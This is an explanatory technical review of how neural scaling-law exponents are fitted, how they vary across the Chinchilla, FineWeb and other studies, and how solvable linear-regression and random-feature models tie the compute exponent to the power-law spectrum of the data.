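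Two 2026 papers reanalyzed the Chinchilla data. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the two-term law with a small neural network trained to predict the loss from model size and data. On runs held out from the fit, its mean squared error was a little over half that of the two-term law. They then found the lowest loss the network predicted at each budget, fitted a power law with a floor to those losses, and got α = 0.16. Liu and Gore fixed α at 1/6, as their theory requires, and found that it fit the compute-optimal points well for both Chinchilla and Farseer, a model family trained independently by other researchers. Fixing the exponent in advance tests whether the data are compatible with 1/6, but doesn't measure how far the exponent could be from it.

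The values 0.154, 0.178 and 0.16 thus all come from one set of runs that DeepMind did by 2022, and so does half of the support for 1/6. Their closeness is some evidence that the methods of analysis agree, but very little evidence that another dataset or architecture would give the same exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained new models, with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, on an educational subset of FineWeb. Fitting the two-term law to these models gave α = 0.21 and a floor of 2.80 nats. The FineWeb runs of Ferbach and colleagues gave an α of 0.065 to 0.074 and a floor near 1. The text was similar, so the threefold difference in α must come from the models, the training and the fits, including the very different floors.

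### One power law or two

A single power law may be the wrong shape. Ferbach and colleagues also fitted a broken power law,

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f),

in which a is the floor, the term with the larger exponent c dominates the early improvement, and the term with the smaller exponent f takes over later. In their text they give about 0.115 for the steep exponent and 0.032 for the shallow one. Their tables give 0.125 and 0.034 when compute excludes embeddings, and 0.211 and 0.030 when it includes them. They suggest that the familiar 0.05 may be an average over two phases.

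If that is right, an exponent from small runs overstates the proportional gains at large scale, and a single power law may count much of the shallow term as irreducible loss. In the fit that includes embeddings, that term is 2.68·C^(−0.030). Each doubling of compute shrinks it by only 2%, so over a few orders of magnitude it is hard to tell from a floor. At the top of the range studied, it already accounts for more than 70% of the gain from the next doubling, about 0.047 of 0.065 nats.

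But the evidence for the break depends heavily on how compute is counted. With embeddings included, R² rises from 0.9971 for the single power law to 0.99996 for the broken one. Without them, the single power law reaches 0.9998, and the broken law does no better. Embeddings make up a larger share of the count in small models, so including them bends the lower end of the curve. The broken law also has two more adjustable constants for each optimizer, so it would fit somewhat better even if there were no second phase.

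### Compute, windows and schedules

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling-law studies and found that they differ in the equation, the training setup and the method of optimizing the fit, any of which can change the fitted law. Besides the floor, five sources of error matter most for the compute exponent.

The fitted exponent depends on how compute is counted. With a fitted floor, Ferbach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.065 without embeddings, 0.069 with attention compute added, and 0.074 with embeddings but no attention compute. Counting one embedding matrix nearly quadruples the compute of their smallest model, which has about 7 million other parameters, but adds only 5% for the largest. The same fall in loss then spans a shorter range of compute, so the curve looks steeper. The effect is smaller for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues compared a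 detailed count with 6ND for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10%.

The fitted exponent depends on the range of compute used in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and final thirds of the points along their compute frontier. The slopes differed, which means the frontier curves, but they left this curvature out of their main analysis. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the best-fit parameters were sensitive to the range even for the Chinchilla data. In almost every case they trimmed both ends of the range by hand because their fits were unreliable there. Their confidence intervals don't include the effect of this trimming, so the total error on their exponent of 0.16 is unknown. They left measuring that effect to future work.

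When fitted separately at each model size, the data exponent α_D varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the two-term law assumes a single value. With α_N at 0.35, that range would put the compute exponent α between 0.16 and 0.22. Some of the variation is surely noise, because each fit has few points.

**The ratio of tokens to parameters.** *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares fits to two designs of training runs, one in which parameters and tokens rise together and one in which they vary more freely. The algebra shows why the design matters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and

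L = E + A·N^(−α_N) + B·20^(−α_D)·N^(−α_D).

When every run uses the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the loss penalties for limited model size and limited training data both depend only on the parameter count N, so researchers can't tell from the data which penalty is which. They can still use these runs to measure how loss changes with scale at that ratio, but not to establish that the ratio is optimal or that it stays optimal at larger budgets.

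Hoffmann and colleagues found that a learning-rate schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raises the final loss. If this affects small runs more than large ones, the fitted curve will be too steep. For example, if the loss is 5% too high for the smallest runs and correct for the largest, and the sweep covers four orders of magnitude, a fit without a floor gives an exponent about 0.005 too high, which is a tenth of Kaplan's value. Errors in the learning rate itself may matter less. Ferbach and colleagues estimated that a learning rate that is off by 50% would raise the loss by only about 0.003 nats.

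Sweeps have many small runs and few large ones because large runs take far more compute, although the large runs give the most information about the floor. Ferbach and colleagues trained their smallest model in 0.4 hours on one GPU, while their largest took 626 hours on a faster one. Researchers also tune large runs less. Above roughly 660 million parameters, Ferbach and colleagues set the learning rate by extrapolating from smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues used an error measure that gives less weight to outliers, and found that a more conventional setting fitted the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly.

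### A thousandfold more compute

The two fits to the Chinchilla data show how this uncertainty affects a long extrapolation. Multiplying Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens each by √1000, or about 31.6, gives 2.2 trillion parameters, 44 trillion tokens and a thousand times the compute. With Hoffmann's published constants, the penalty for model size falls from 0.083 to 0.026 nats and the penalty for data from 0.163 to 0.062, so the loss falls by 0.159 nats. With Besiroglu's constants, the model-size penalty falls from 0.081 to 0.025 and the data penalty from 0.075 to 0.021, so the loss falls by 0.111 nats.

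| Constants | α | Floor | Chinchilla's loss | Loss at 1,000× compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 0.154 | 1.690 | 1.937 | 1.778 | 0.159 |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 0.155 | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.773 | 0.148 |
| Besiroglu | 0.178 | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.863 | 0.111 |

The middle row uses more precise constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source files of the original paper. Rounding accounts for 0.011 nats of the difference between the two forecasts, and the better fit accounts for the other 0.037.

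As with a single doubling, the fit with the larger exponent predicts the smaller improvement because its floor is higher. Besiroglu's constants predict that an infinite increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.157 nats, slightly less than Hoffmann's published constants predict for a thousandfold increase.

Besiroglu's constants fit the recovered data better, but their estimated loss floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale. The extrapolation is also very long. Chinchilla used about 200 times the largest compute budget in Approach 2, and a run a thousand times larger than Chinchilla would use about 200,000 times that budget.

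## How the spectrum of the data sets the exponent

Fitting a curve to losses measures the compute exponent α but doesn't explain its value. To explain it, theorists have studied learning problems simple enough to solve on paper, mostly linear regressions. In these problems the reducible loss has a model-size term and a data term, as in Chinchilla's law, and α depends largely on how unevenly the data's variance is spread across directions.

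### Covariance and principal directions

Neighboring pixels in a black-and-white photograph usually show the same object, so they tend to be bright together or dark together. Suppose we measure the brightness of the same two neighboring pixels in each photograph of a large collection, subtract each pixel's average over the collection, and scale each pixel's values to have variance 1. If the product of the two measurements averages 0.9, then the covariance matrix, a table of these averages for every pair of pixels, has 1 in its two diagonal entries and 0.9 in the other two.

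If each photograph is a point on a graph, with one pixel's brightness on each axis, the points form a long, thin cloud. Along the cloud's long axis both pixels brighten together, and the variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Along its short axis one pixel brightens as the other darkens, and the variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. These axes are the principal directions of the data (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), and the variances along them are the matrix's eigenvalues, λ. A single number per photograph, the shared brightness, therefore accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95%.

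Whole images work the same way, with many more directions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels per image and three color values per pixel, so its covariance matrix has 3,072 eigenvalues. The directions with the largest eigenvalues are broad patterns, such as a light top half above a dark bottom half, and those with smaller eigenvalues are increasingly fine detail. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum of the data.

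Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, plotted the spectra of CIFAR-10 and of WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles in which they replaced each token with the 768 numbers that represent it inside GPT-2. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, both spectra roughly follow a power law,

λ_k ∝ k^(−b),

where k is the position in the list and b is the spectrum exponent. A larger b means a steeper spectrum, with more of the variance in the first few directions. If the power law held from the first eigenvalue and never ended, the directions after the hundredth would contain 36% of the variance at b = 1.2, 7.6% at b = 1.5 and 0.6% at b = 2.

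Analysts who use principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing data, usually hope for a gap in the spectrum so that they can keep the few directions above it and discard the rest as noise. A power-law spectrum has no gap, so there is no natural cutoff. As Maloney and colleagues point out, including more directions always captures more of the variance, which allows the loss to keep falling as models grow.

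### Why natural data has a power-law spectrum

Researchers have known since 1987 that photographs have power-law statistics. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), which reviews this work, describes the pattern as a type of scale invariance, meaning that the correlations between pixels look alike at different magnifications. One explanation, from 1997, is that an image is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

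A counting argument shows how scale invariance determines b. Suppose an image has equal contrast at every scale, so patterns one to two pixels wide contribute as much variance as patterns two to four pixels wide. Halving the width of a pattern lets four times as many independent copies fit into the image, twice as many across and twice as many down. The same variance is then spread over four times as many directions, so each gets a quarter as much. Multiplying the rank k by four therefore divides the eigenvalue by four, so λ_k ∝ 1/k, or b = 1.

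Real images have somewhat less contrast in fine detail, so their spectra are steeper. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, measured b = 1.29 for CIFAR-10 over the first 100 eigenvalues and 1.35 over eigenvalues 11 to 200. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, compared several image collections with uncorrelated random numbers. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), they found that after about ten large eigenvalues, every real collection had a power-law spectrum with b of at most 1.5, whether it showed nature or manufactured objects. The random numbers had a nearly flat spectrum. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) shows roughly power-law spectra for photographs of faces and for patches of ImageNet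 pictures.

Data other than images also have power-law spectra. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) lists protein sequences and recordings of neural populations among them. We would expect something similar for text, because if every word in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, the eigenvalues are close to the word frequencies, which fall roughly as 1/k (Zipf's law). But a language model soon replaces these coordinates with others, and each way of turning tokens into numbers has its own spectrum, so the spectrum of "the data" is less well defined for text than for pixels.

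b is also hard to measure. A sample of 500 images has at most 500 nonzero eigenvalues, so the measured spectrum drops sharply near the end of the sample even if the true one continues. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, because it adds variance in every direction and hides the small eigenvalues. Fleig calculated how both effects change a known power law, including how far the top eigenvalues scatter from one sample to the next, so that researchers can tell these distortions from real structure.

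### From the spectrum to the exponent

The simplest problem with a scaling law is to predict a number y from inputs x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, one for each principal direction, when the truth is

y = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + w_3·x_3 + ... + noise.

A model has to learn the coefficients w_k. Its loss is the average squared error instead of the cross-entropy, and the floor, E, is the variance of the noise. Leaving the coefficient of direction k at zero adds λ_k·w_k² to the loss. The theory assumes that these contributions also follow a power law, λ_k·w_k² ∝ k^(−a). The target exponent, a, has to be above 1 for their sum to be finite.

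Suppose that the model has M parameters and uses them for the first M directions. It misses everything beyond M, so even after unlimited training its reducible loss is about

(M + 1)^(−a) + (M + 2)^(−a) + ... ≈ M^(−(a−1))/(a − 1).

The model-size exponent is a − 1, and the spectrum has no effect on it except through a.

The dependence on b comes from training time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each coefficient slightly to reduce the error. In direction k, one step multiplies the remaining error in the coefficient by 1 − γλ_k, where γ is the step size. After t steps the factor is (1 − γλ_k)^t, or roughly e^(−γλ_k·t), which is close to zero if γλ_k·t is well above 1 and close to one if it is well below 1. So after t steps the model has learned the directions for which λ_k·t exceeds about 1 (taking γ as 1) and very little of the others.

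With λ_k = k^(−b), the boundary lies at k = t^(1/b). The loss from the directions beyond it is about (t^(1/b))^(−(a−1)), or

t^(−(a−1)/b).

At b = 1.5, for example, the hundredth direction has an eigenvalue of 0.001 and takes about 1,000 steps to learn, while the two-hundredth takes about 2,800. Doubling the number of learned directions always takes 2^b times as many steps, so a steep spectrum makes the later directions slow to learn.

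In one-pass training every step uses a new example, as in most language-model training, so t is also the amount of data. Each step costs an amount of arithmetic proportional to M, which makes the compute C = M·t up to a constant. The best use of a budget is to make the model just large enough for the directions it has time to learn, M = t^(1/b), or t = M^b. Then C = M^(b+1), and

M ∝ C^(1/(b+1)), t ∝ C^(b/(b+1)), reducible loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(b+1)).

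The compute exponent is therefore

α = (a − 1)/(b + 1).

The general rule for the compute-optimal curve, 1/α = 1/α_N + 1/α_D, gives the same exponent. With α_N = a − 1 and α_D = (a − 1)/b, the sum is (1 + b)/(a − 1), so α = (a − 1)/(1 + b).

At b = 1.5, a compute budget of 10^10 is best used on 10,000 parameters and a million steps. The ten-thousandth direction has an eigenvalue of 10^(−6), so a million steps are just enough to learn it. Doubling only the parameters would gain little, because the new directions have even smaller eigenvalues and the model would barely learn them in a million steps. Doubling only the steps would also gain little, because the model would soon run out of directions to learn. The best use of twice the compute is 32% more parameters and 52% more steps, which lets the model learn 32% more directions.

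*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out how the loss behaves when training continues past the balance point. While t is below about M^b, the loss contains two power laws, one in M and one in t. Beyond that, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls exponentially, and soon only the loss from the missing directions remains.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, obtained the same compute exponent for a slightly more realistic model. Its inputs are M random mixtures of all the principal directions, as in a network with random initial weights, instead of the first M directions themselves. They used methods from statistical physics to derive equations for the whole course of training, and simulations of models with 32 to 1,024 parameters followed the predicted curve. The formula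 holds only when a − 1 is less than 2b, because random mixtures limit how quickly the loss can fall on very easy targets. They note that natural data rarely violates this condition. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) still uses the simpler model, with the top directions as inputs, as its basic setting.

### When all coefficients are equally likely to be large

To get a number for α from the spectrum alone, one has to assume something about the target. The neutral choice is that the coefficients w_k are about the same size in every direction, so that knowing how much the data varies in a direction reveals nothing about how much that direction matters per unit of variation. The contribution λ_k·w_k² then falls as fast as λ_k, which means a = b and

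α = (b − 1)/(b + 1).

| b | Model-size exponent, b − 1 | Data exponent, (b − 1)/b | α | Gain per doubling | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 6% | about 2,000× |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 13% | 32× |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 21% | 8× |

Under this assumption, each doubling of compute gains more when the spectrum is steeper. A steeper spectrum has two opposing effects. Less of the target lies in the later directions, which raises a − 1, but those directions take longer to learn, which raises b + 1. The first effect is larger when a and b rise together. When they change separately, a steeper spectrum can reduce the gain per doubling.

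α goes to zero as b approaches 1, and it stays below 1 however steep the spectrum is. Solving the formula for b gives b = (1 + α)/(1 − α). The published Chinchilla constants give an exponent of 0.154, which corresponds to b of about 1.36, and the corrected exponent of 0.178 corresponds to 1.43. Even the most widely separated exponents from fits with a floor, 0.065 from Ferbach and colleagues and 0.21 from Barkeshli's two-layer models, correspond to b of only 1.14 and 1.53. The spectra of real image collections have values of b in much the same range.

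That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because small differences in b produce large differences in the returns to compute. Paquette and colleagues measured b as 1.29 and 1.35 for the same images, depending only on which eigenvalues they included in the fit. These values give exponents of 0.127 and 0.149, so halving the reducible loss would take about 240 times the compute in the first case and about 105 times in the second.

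Comparing the exponents for model size and data separately is a stricter check. At b = 1.36 the formulas give 0.36 for model size and 0.27 for data, close to the published Chinchilla values of 0.34 and 0.28. At b = 1.43 they give 0.43 and 0.30, while the corrected values are 0.35 and 0.37. Under the theory, the data exponent is the smaller one for any b above 1, so the amount of data must grow faster than the model. Bordelon and colleagues cited the small imbalance in Chinchilla's published results as support for this, but the corrected fit has a slight imbalance in the other direction.

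The theory describes squared errors, while language models minimize cross-entropy. Near the best possible predictor, the excess cross-entropy is roughly quadratic in the errors of the model's outputs, so the two should fall with the same exponent there, but they may not farther away. For this reason, Volkova and colleagues don't compare theoretical and measured losses directly. They assume instead that some unknown power relates each term of one law to the matching term of the other. If that power isn't 1, a measured α implies a different value of b.

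### A theorem for one-pass training

The derivation above treats each direction as either learned or not learned, and it ignores the noise in the training examples. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved that the result survives without these shortcuts. They assumed the following:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with eigenvalues λ_k = k^(−b) and b above 1.
- The output is a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ² = 1.
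- The true coefficients are random and uncorrelated, with the same variance in every direction, so that a = b.
- The model sees M fixed random mixtures of the inputs and learns one coefficient for each.
- Training goes once through D examples, one per step. The step size starts at a small constant γ and halves at regular intervals.

Then, except for a chance that shrinks exponentially as M grows, the average loss is

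L = σ² + Θ(M^(−(b−1))) + Θ((γD′)^(−(b−1)/b)), with D′ = D/log D.

The symbol Θ means that the term lies between two multiples of the expression in brackets, with multipliers that depend only on b. The result holds for every M and D, which improves on the work of Bordelon and colleagues, who derived their separate exponents by letting all but one of the resources become infinite. The logarithm in D′ comes from the shrinking step size. With a constant step size and an average over all the steps, D replaces D′.

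The theorem also settles a conflict between scaling laws and older statistics. A model always fits some of the noise in its training examples. In ordinary least squares with many more examples than parameters, this adds an error of about σ²M/D, called the variance, which grows with the size of the model. Classical theory therefore expects a model that is too large for its data to get worse, whereas the fitted laws have no term that rises with model size. Lin and colleagues calculated the variance for their one-pass model and found it to be of the order

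min{M, (γD′)^(1/b)} / D′.

The second quantity in the braces is the number of directions that training has had time to learn. A coefficient that has barely moved from its starting value has fitted neither the signal nor the noise in its direction. With b = 1.5 and a million examples, and ignoring γ and the logarithm, training learns about 10,000 directions, so a model with a billion parameters fits about as much noise as a model with 10,000. Statisticians call this kind of effect implicit regularization, because the training method restrains the model without a penalty in the loss.

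The variance is therefore never of a larger order than the other two terms. If the model is small and has learned all its directions, D′ is larger than M^b, so M/D′ is smaller than the model-size term M^(−(b−1)). If the model is large, the ratio of the variance to the data term is γ. Lin and colleagues describe the variance as strictly higher order, meaning that it becomes negligible in comparison. With a constant γ, this doesn't follow from their formula for large models, because the variance falls with the same power of D as the data term. It raises the constant in front without changing the exponent, so a fit can't distinguish it from the data term.

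Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws for the same reason, since they usually see each text only once or a few times. They cite an earlier study in which models trained for up to seven passes over the same data no longer followed the simple law.

The theorem fixes the exponents but only loosely constrains the gain from any single doubling, because the true loss could vary between the two bounds. In simulations, the loss deviates little from the predicted power laws. Lin and colleagues fitted the two-term law to losses averaged over 1,000 random problems. At b = 1.5, they found exponents of 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, compared with theoretical values of 0.50 and 0.33. At b = 2, they found 1.07 and 0.49, compared with 1.00 and 0.50. Combining each pair gives an exponent for compute of 0.21 at b = 1.5 and 0.34 at b = 2, within 0.01 of the predicted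 0.20 and 0.33.

Not every spectrum produces a power law in the loss. Lin and colleagues also proved a version for eigenvalues that fall only slightly faster than 1/k,

λ_k ≈ 1/(k·log^p(k + 1)), with p above 1.

Each term of the reducible loss then falls as a power of a logarithm, 1/log^(p−1)(M) for model size and 1/log^(p−1)(γD′) for data. If p = 2 and we treat the bounds as equalities, the reducible loss on the compute-optimal curve is proportional to 1/log C, so halving it requires squaring the compute. Doubling compute reduces this loss by about 2.4% at C = 10^12 and 1.2% at C = 10^24. Over a few orders of magnitude, the curve would look much like a power law with a very small exponent, but extrapolating that power law would overestimate the gains from more compute.

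Another theorem in the same paper covers targets for which a differs from b.

### Training to convergence

Maloney and colleagues solved a closely related problem two years earlier, without the limit on training time. They also start from inputs with a power-law spectrum and a model that sees M random mixtures of them. But their model finds the best coefficients for its D examples exactly, by solving the regression equations, with a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting. They found that the loss closely follows

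L ∝ (1/M + 1/D)^(b−1).

When one of the two resources is much scarcer than the other, the scarce one determines the loss, and adding more of the other barely lowers the loss. The formula has the same shape as the law Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models.

The data exponent is b − 1 for a model trained to convergence and (b − 1)/b for one trained in a single pass. Training to convergence lets a model learn roughly one new direction from each new example, while taking only one step per example lets it learn only D^(1/b) directions from D examples. At b = 1.5, learning 10,000 directions takes roughly 10,000 examples when training to convergence and a million in a single pass.

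Learning from fewer examples takes more compute, which the model of Maloney and colleagues leaves out because it treats training as complete from the start. We can estimate the extra compute by assuming that the network converges by gradient descent over the full dataset. It needs M^b steps to learn M directions, and each step now passes all M examples through all M parameters. The compute is therefore M^(b+2) instead of M^(b+1), and α falls to (b − 1)/(b + 2). At b = 1.5, α is 0.14 instead of 0.20, which is a gain of 9% per doubling instead of 13%. The same spectrum can thus give different compute exponents, depending on how the network uses its data.

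Without the penalty on large coefficients, the loss in this model has a sharp peak where M equals D, even if the examples contain no noise. The best penalty removes the peak, and the loss falls steadily as the model grows. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' explanation of one-pass training, where stopping early takes the place of the penalty.

The exponent b − 1 applies only to the scarce resource. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), a review of solvable linear models, explains that increasing the plentiful resource often brings the loss down to its plateau with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. Only the scaling with the scarce resource depends on the input covariance and the target. An experimenter who varies the plentiful resource can therefore measure a clean power law whose exponent is unrelated to the spectrum.

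Maloney and colleagues also gave the spectrum an end. If the data has only V directions with nonzero variance, the law with the best penalty becomes approximately

L ∝ (1/M + 1/D)^(b−1) − (1/V)^(b−1)

as long as M and D are below V. In simulations with V = 1,000, a large model and no noise, the loss followed the power law and then dropped abruptly to zero when the number of examples reached 1,000. With noise in the examples, and with both M and D beyond V, the loss instead continued to fall in proportion to 1/D. A power law in the loss therefore lasts only as long as the power law in the spectrum. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of such an end in language models, and suggested fitting the corrected formula to larger ones to estimate V for text.

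### What nonlinear features inherit

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a linear model of the pixels has at most 3,072 directions to learn, and its scaling law should stop where that spectrum ends. Neural networks, however, continue to improve far beyond that size.

Maloney and colleagues showed where the additional directions can come from. They passed 15,000 CIFAR-10 images through a layer of random weights. When the layer only formed weighted sums of the pixels, the spectrum still ended at 3,072, because sums of the same inputs add no new directions. When they also set every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU that many networks use, the spectrum became slightly less steep, and the power law continued further as they added features, up to the number of features or the number of images, whichever was smaller. A nonlinear network can therefore keep gaining useful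 directions as long as both the model and the dataset grow.

The theory above applies to such a network only if its features have a spectrum that resembles that of the data. Paquette and colleagues proved that for one random layer they do. The inputs in their theorem are Gaussian with spectrum exponent b above 1, the weights are random and Gaussian, and the nonlinear operation is a polynomial of degree p, such as squaring (p = 2) or cubing (p = 3). With high probability, the k-th eigenvalue of the features is then within constant factors of

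(log^(p−1)(k + 1) / k)^b.

This holds for nearly all the eigenvalues, and the bounds for the last few are looser by further powers of logarithms. The layer does not change the exponent b, and its nonlinearity introduces only the logarithm.

Counting products makes the case p = 2 plausible. Squaring a weighted sum of inputs produces products of pairs, x_i·x_j. For different, independent inputs, the variance of such a product is λ_i·λ_j = (i·j)^(−b), so products with smaller i·j have larger variance. About X·log X pairs have i·j no greater than X. The product with the k-th largest variance therefore has i·j roughly equal to k/log k and variance roughly equal to (log k/k)^b.

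The same count explains how the power law can continue past the number of inputs. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have about 4.7 million different pairwise products. In the theorem, the number of features can approach the p-th power of the number of inputs but must stay below it by some margin.

The logarithm has little effect for large k but a large effect at the ranks researchers can measure. Paquette and colleagues calculated the spectra for inputs with b = 1.31 and features made by squaring or cubing. When they fitted a straight line from the eleventh to the two-hundredth eigenvalue, they found slopes of only 1.06 to 1.17. If a = b held for these features, the formula for α would give 0.13 for the input spectrum, a gain of 9% per doubling, and between 0.03 and 0.08 for the fitted slopes, a gain of 2% to 5%. Spectra with the same exponent in the limit can therefore imply very different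 returns over a practical range.

The proof doesn't cover ReLU or real images, but numerical experiments by Paquette and colleagues suggest that the result extends to both. With ReLU, the larger eigenvalues decayed at nearly the same rate as the input's. Replacing Gaussian inputs with CIFAR-10 images of the same covariance changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few percent, but raised the spectrum for cubed features by up to 30%. In an untrained network with several plain layers, the spectrum stayed close to a power law but became flatter with each layer. All of these layers have random weights. Training changes the weights and therefore the spectrum that later layers receive.

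## When a steeper spectrum raises the gain and when it lowers it

The formula α = (a − 1)/(b + 1) has the spectrum exponent b in its denominator, so a steeper spectrum lowers the compute exponent unless it also raises a. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that steeper spectra bring faster returns to scale. Both results follow from their assumptions, but Bi and Calhoun calculate returns to data instead of compute and hold a different property of the target fixed.

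### The redundancy law

Bi and Calhoun study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Their argument has four premises:

- The variances of the data fall as λ_k ∝ k^(−b).
- The training examples contain noise of variance σ².
- The target has a relative smoothness s, which stays the same when b changes. The contribution of direction k to the target is λ_k^(2s)·g_k², where the numbers g_k² have a finite sum.
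- For each number of examples, D, the analyst picks the penalty μ that gives the lowest error.

The third premise matters most. The g_k² have to fall slightly faster than 1/k for their sum to be finite, so the contributions fall roughly as k^(−2sb−1), and the target exponent a satisfies a − 1 = 2sb. A large s means the target lies mostly in the high-variance directions. The neutral assumption of equal coefficients, a = b, corresponds to s = (b − 1)/(2b), or 0.17 at b = 1.5.

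The penalty causes two kinds of error. It suppresses the directions with variance below μ, and the part of the target in those directions is about μ^(2s). A smaller penalty reduces this loss but lets the model fit noise in more directions. The noise adds σ²/D times the effective dimension,

d(μ) = λ_1/(λ_1 + μ) + λ_2/(λ_2 + μ) + λ_3/(λ_3 + μ) + ...

A direction with variance far above μ adds nearly 1 to this sum, and one with variance far below μ adds about λ_k/μ. If λ_k = k^(−b), the first μ^(−1/b) directions have variance above μ. The later ones together add about μ^(−1/b)/(b − 1), so the sum is proportional to μ^(−1/b). For example, with b = 2 and μ = 0.0001, 100 directions have variance above μ and the effective dimension is about 157.

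The total error above the floor is then about

μ^(2s) + (σ²/D)·μ^(−1/b).

The best penalty makes the two terms similar in size, which requires μ ∝ D^(−1/(2s + 1/b)). With that penalty, the error falls as D^(−2s/(2s + 1/b)). At s = 0.25, this data exponent has magnitude 0.375 for b = 1.2 and 0.5 for b = 2, so the error falls faster with more data when the spectrum is steeper.

The paper's first premise contains a slip. It gives the eigenvalues as i^(−1/β), with β above 1, but uses an effective dimension of μ^(−1/β), which by the derivation above corresponds to eigenvalues of i^(−β). Taken literally, the premise makes the effective dimension infinite. At β = 2, the eigenvalues would be 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, falling so slowly that the sum of λ_k/μ diverges for any penalty μ. The theorem works if β is the exponent b, which also fits Bi and Calhoun's description of a large β as a steep spectrum.

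They call 1/β the redundancy of the data, which can mislead because it makes a flat spectrum count as redundant. In the everyday sense, an image is redundant when neighboring pixels repeat each other, and that repetition produces a steep spectrum.

The formula is older than Bi and Calhoun's paper. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the classical rate for noisy data, which statisticians had derived in the 2000s, and gives the rate for data without noise as 2sb. Bi and Calhoun add the interpretation that the spectrum controls the returns to scale.

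### Holding s fixed or holding a fixed

Multiplying the top and bottom of the data exponent by b gives

2s/(2s + 1/b) = 2sb/(2sb + 1) = (a − 1)/a.

The formula no longer depends on the spectrum, so if two datasets have the same target exponent a, ridge regression gains equally from more examples on both, however steep their spectra are. The noiseless rate, 2sb, also depends only on a, because it equals a − 1.

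The compute exponent for one-pass training can also be written in terms of either a or s:

α = (a − 1)/(b + 1) = 2sb/(1 + b).

The gain rises with b when s is fixed and falls with b when a is fixed. The next table shows this for b = 1.2 and b = 2.

| | s = 0.25, b = 1.2 | s = 0.25, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 1.2 | a = 1.5, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent, ridge regression, (a − 1)/a | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
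| Model-size exponent, one pass, a − 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Data exponent, one pass, (a − 1)/b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Compute exponent α, one pass | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Gain per doubling of compute | 17% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| Compute to halve the reducible loss | 13× | 8× | 21× | 64× |

Measuring returns against compute instead of data matters even in Bi and Calhoun's own setting. With the best penalty, ridge regression learns K ≈ D^(1/a) directions, so D ≈ K^a. If gradient descent does the fitting, it needs about K^b steps, and each step processes K^a examples with at least K parameters. Compute is then K^(a+b+1), and the compute exponent is (a − 1)/(a + b + 1). As b goes from 1.2 to 2, this exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.20 if s is held at 0.25, but falls from 0.14 to 0.11 if a is held at 1.5.

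### Weak directions are slow to learn

Suppose that a = 1.5 and a model has to learn the first 100 directions under one of two spectra, with b = 1.2 or b = 2. The error from the remaining directions is the same for both spectra, because it depends only on a. But gradient descent takes k^b steps to learn direction k, so the weak directions take longer to learn on the steeper spectrum, even though they matter just as much to the target. The hundredth direction takes about 250 steps at b = 1.2 and 10,000 steps at b = 2, so the same reduction in loss takes 40 times as much compute on the steeper spectrum. For 1,000 directions, the ratio is about 250.

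At fixed s, the target depends less on the weak directions as they become weaker, so the error remaining after t steps is about t^(−2s) whatever the spectrum. With s = 0.25, 10,000 steps leave an error of 1% at both values of b, ignoring constant factors. In that time the model learns 100 directions on the steep spectrum and about 2,150 on the flat one. A much smaller model can therefore reach the same loss in the same number of steps on the steep spectrum, which saves compute.

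In the dynamical model of Bordelon and colleagues, a steeper spectrum at fixed a leaves the exponent of the final loss unchanged, whether parameters or examples are the bottleneck, but it lowers the exponent for training time and therefore the compute exponent. Their simulations at a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 matched the predicted exponents.

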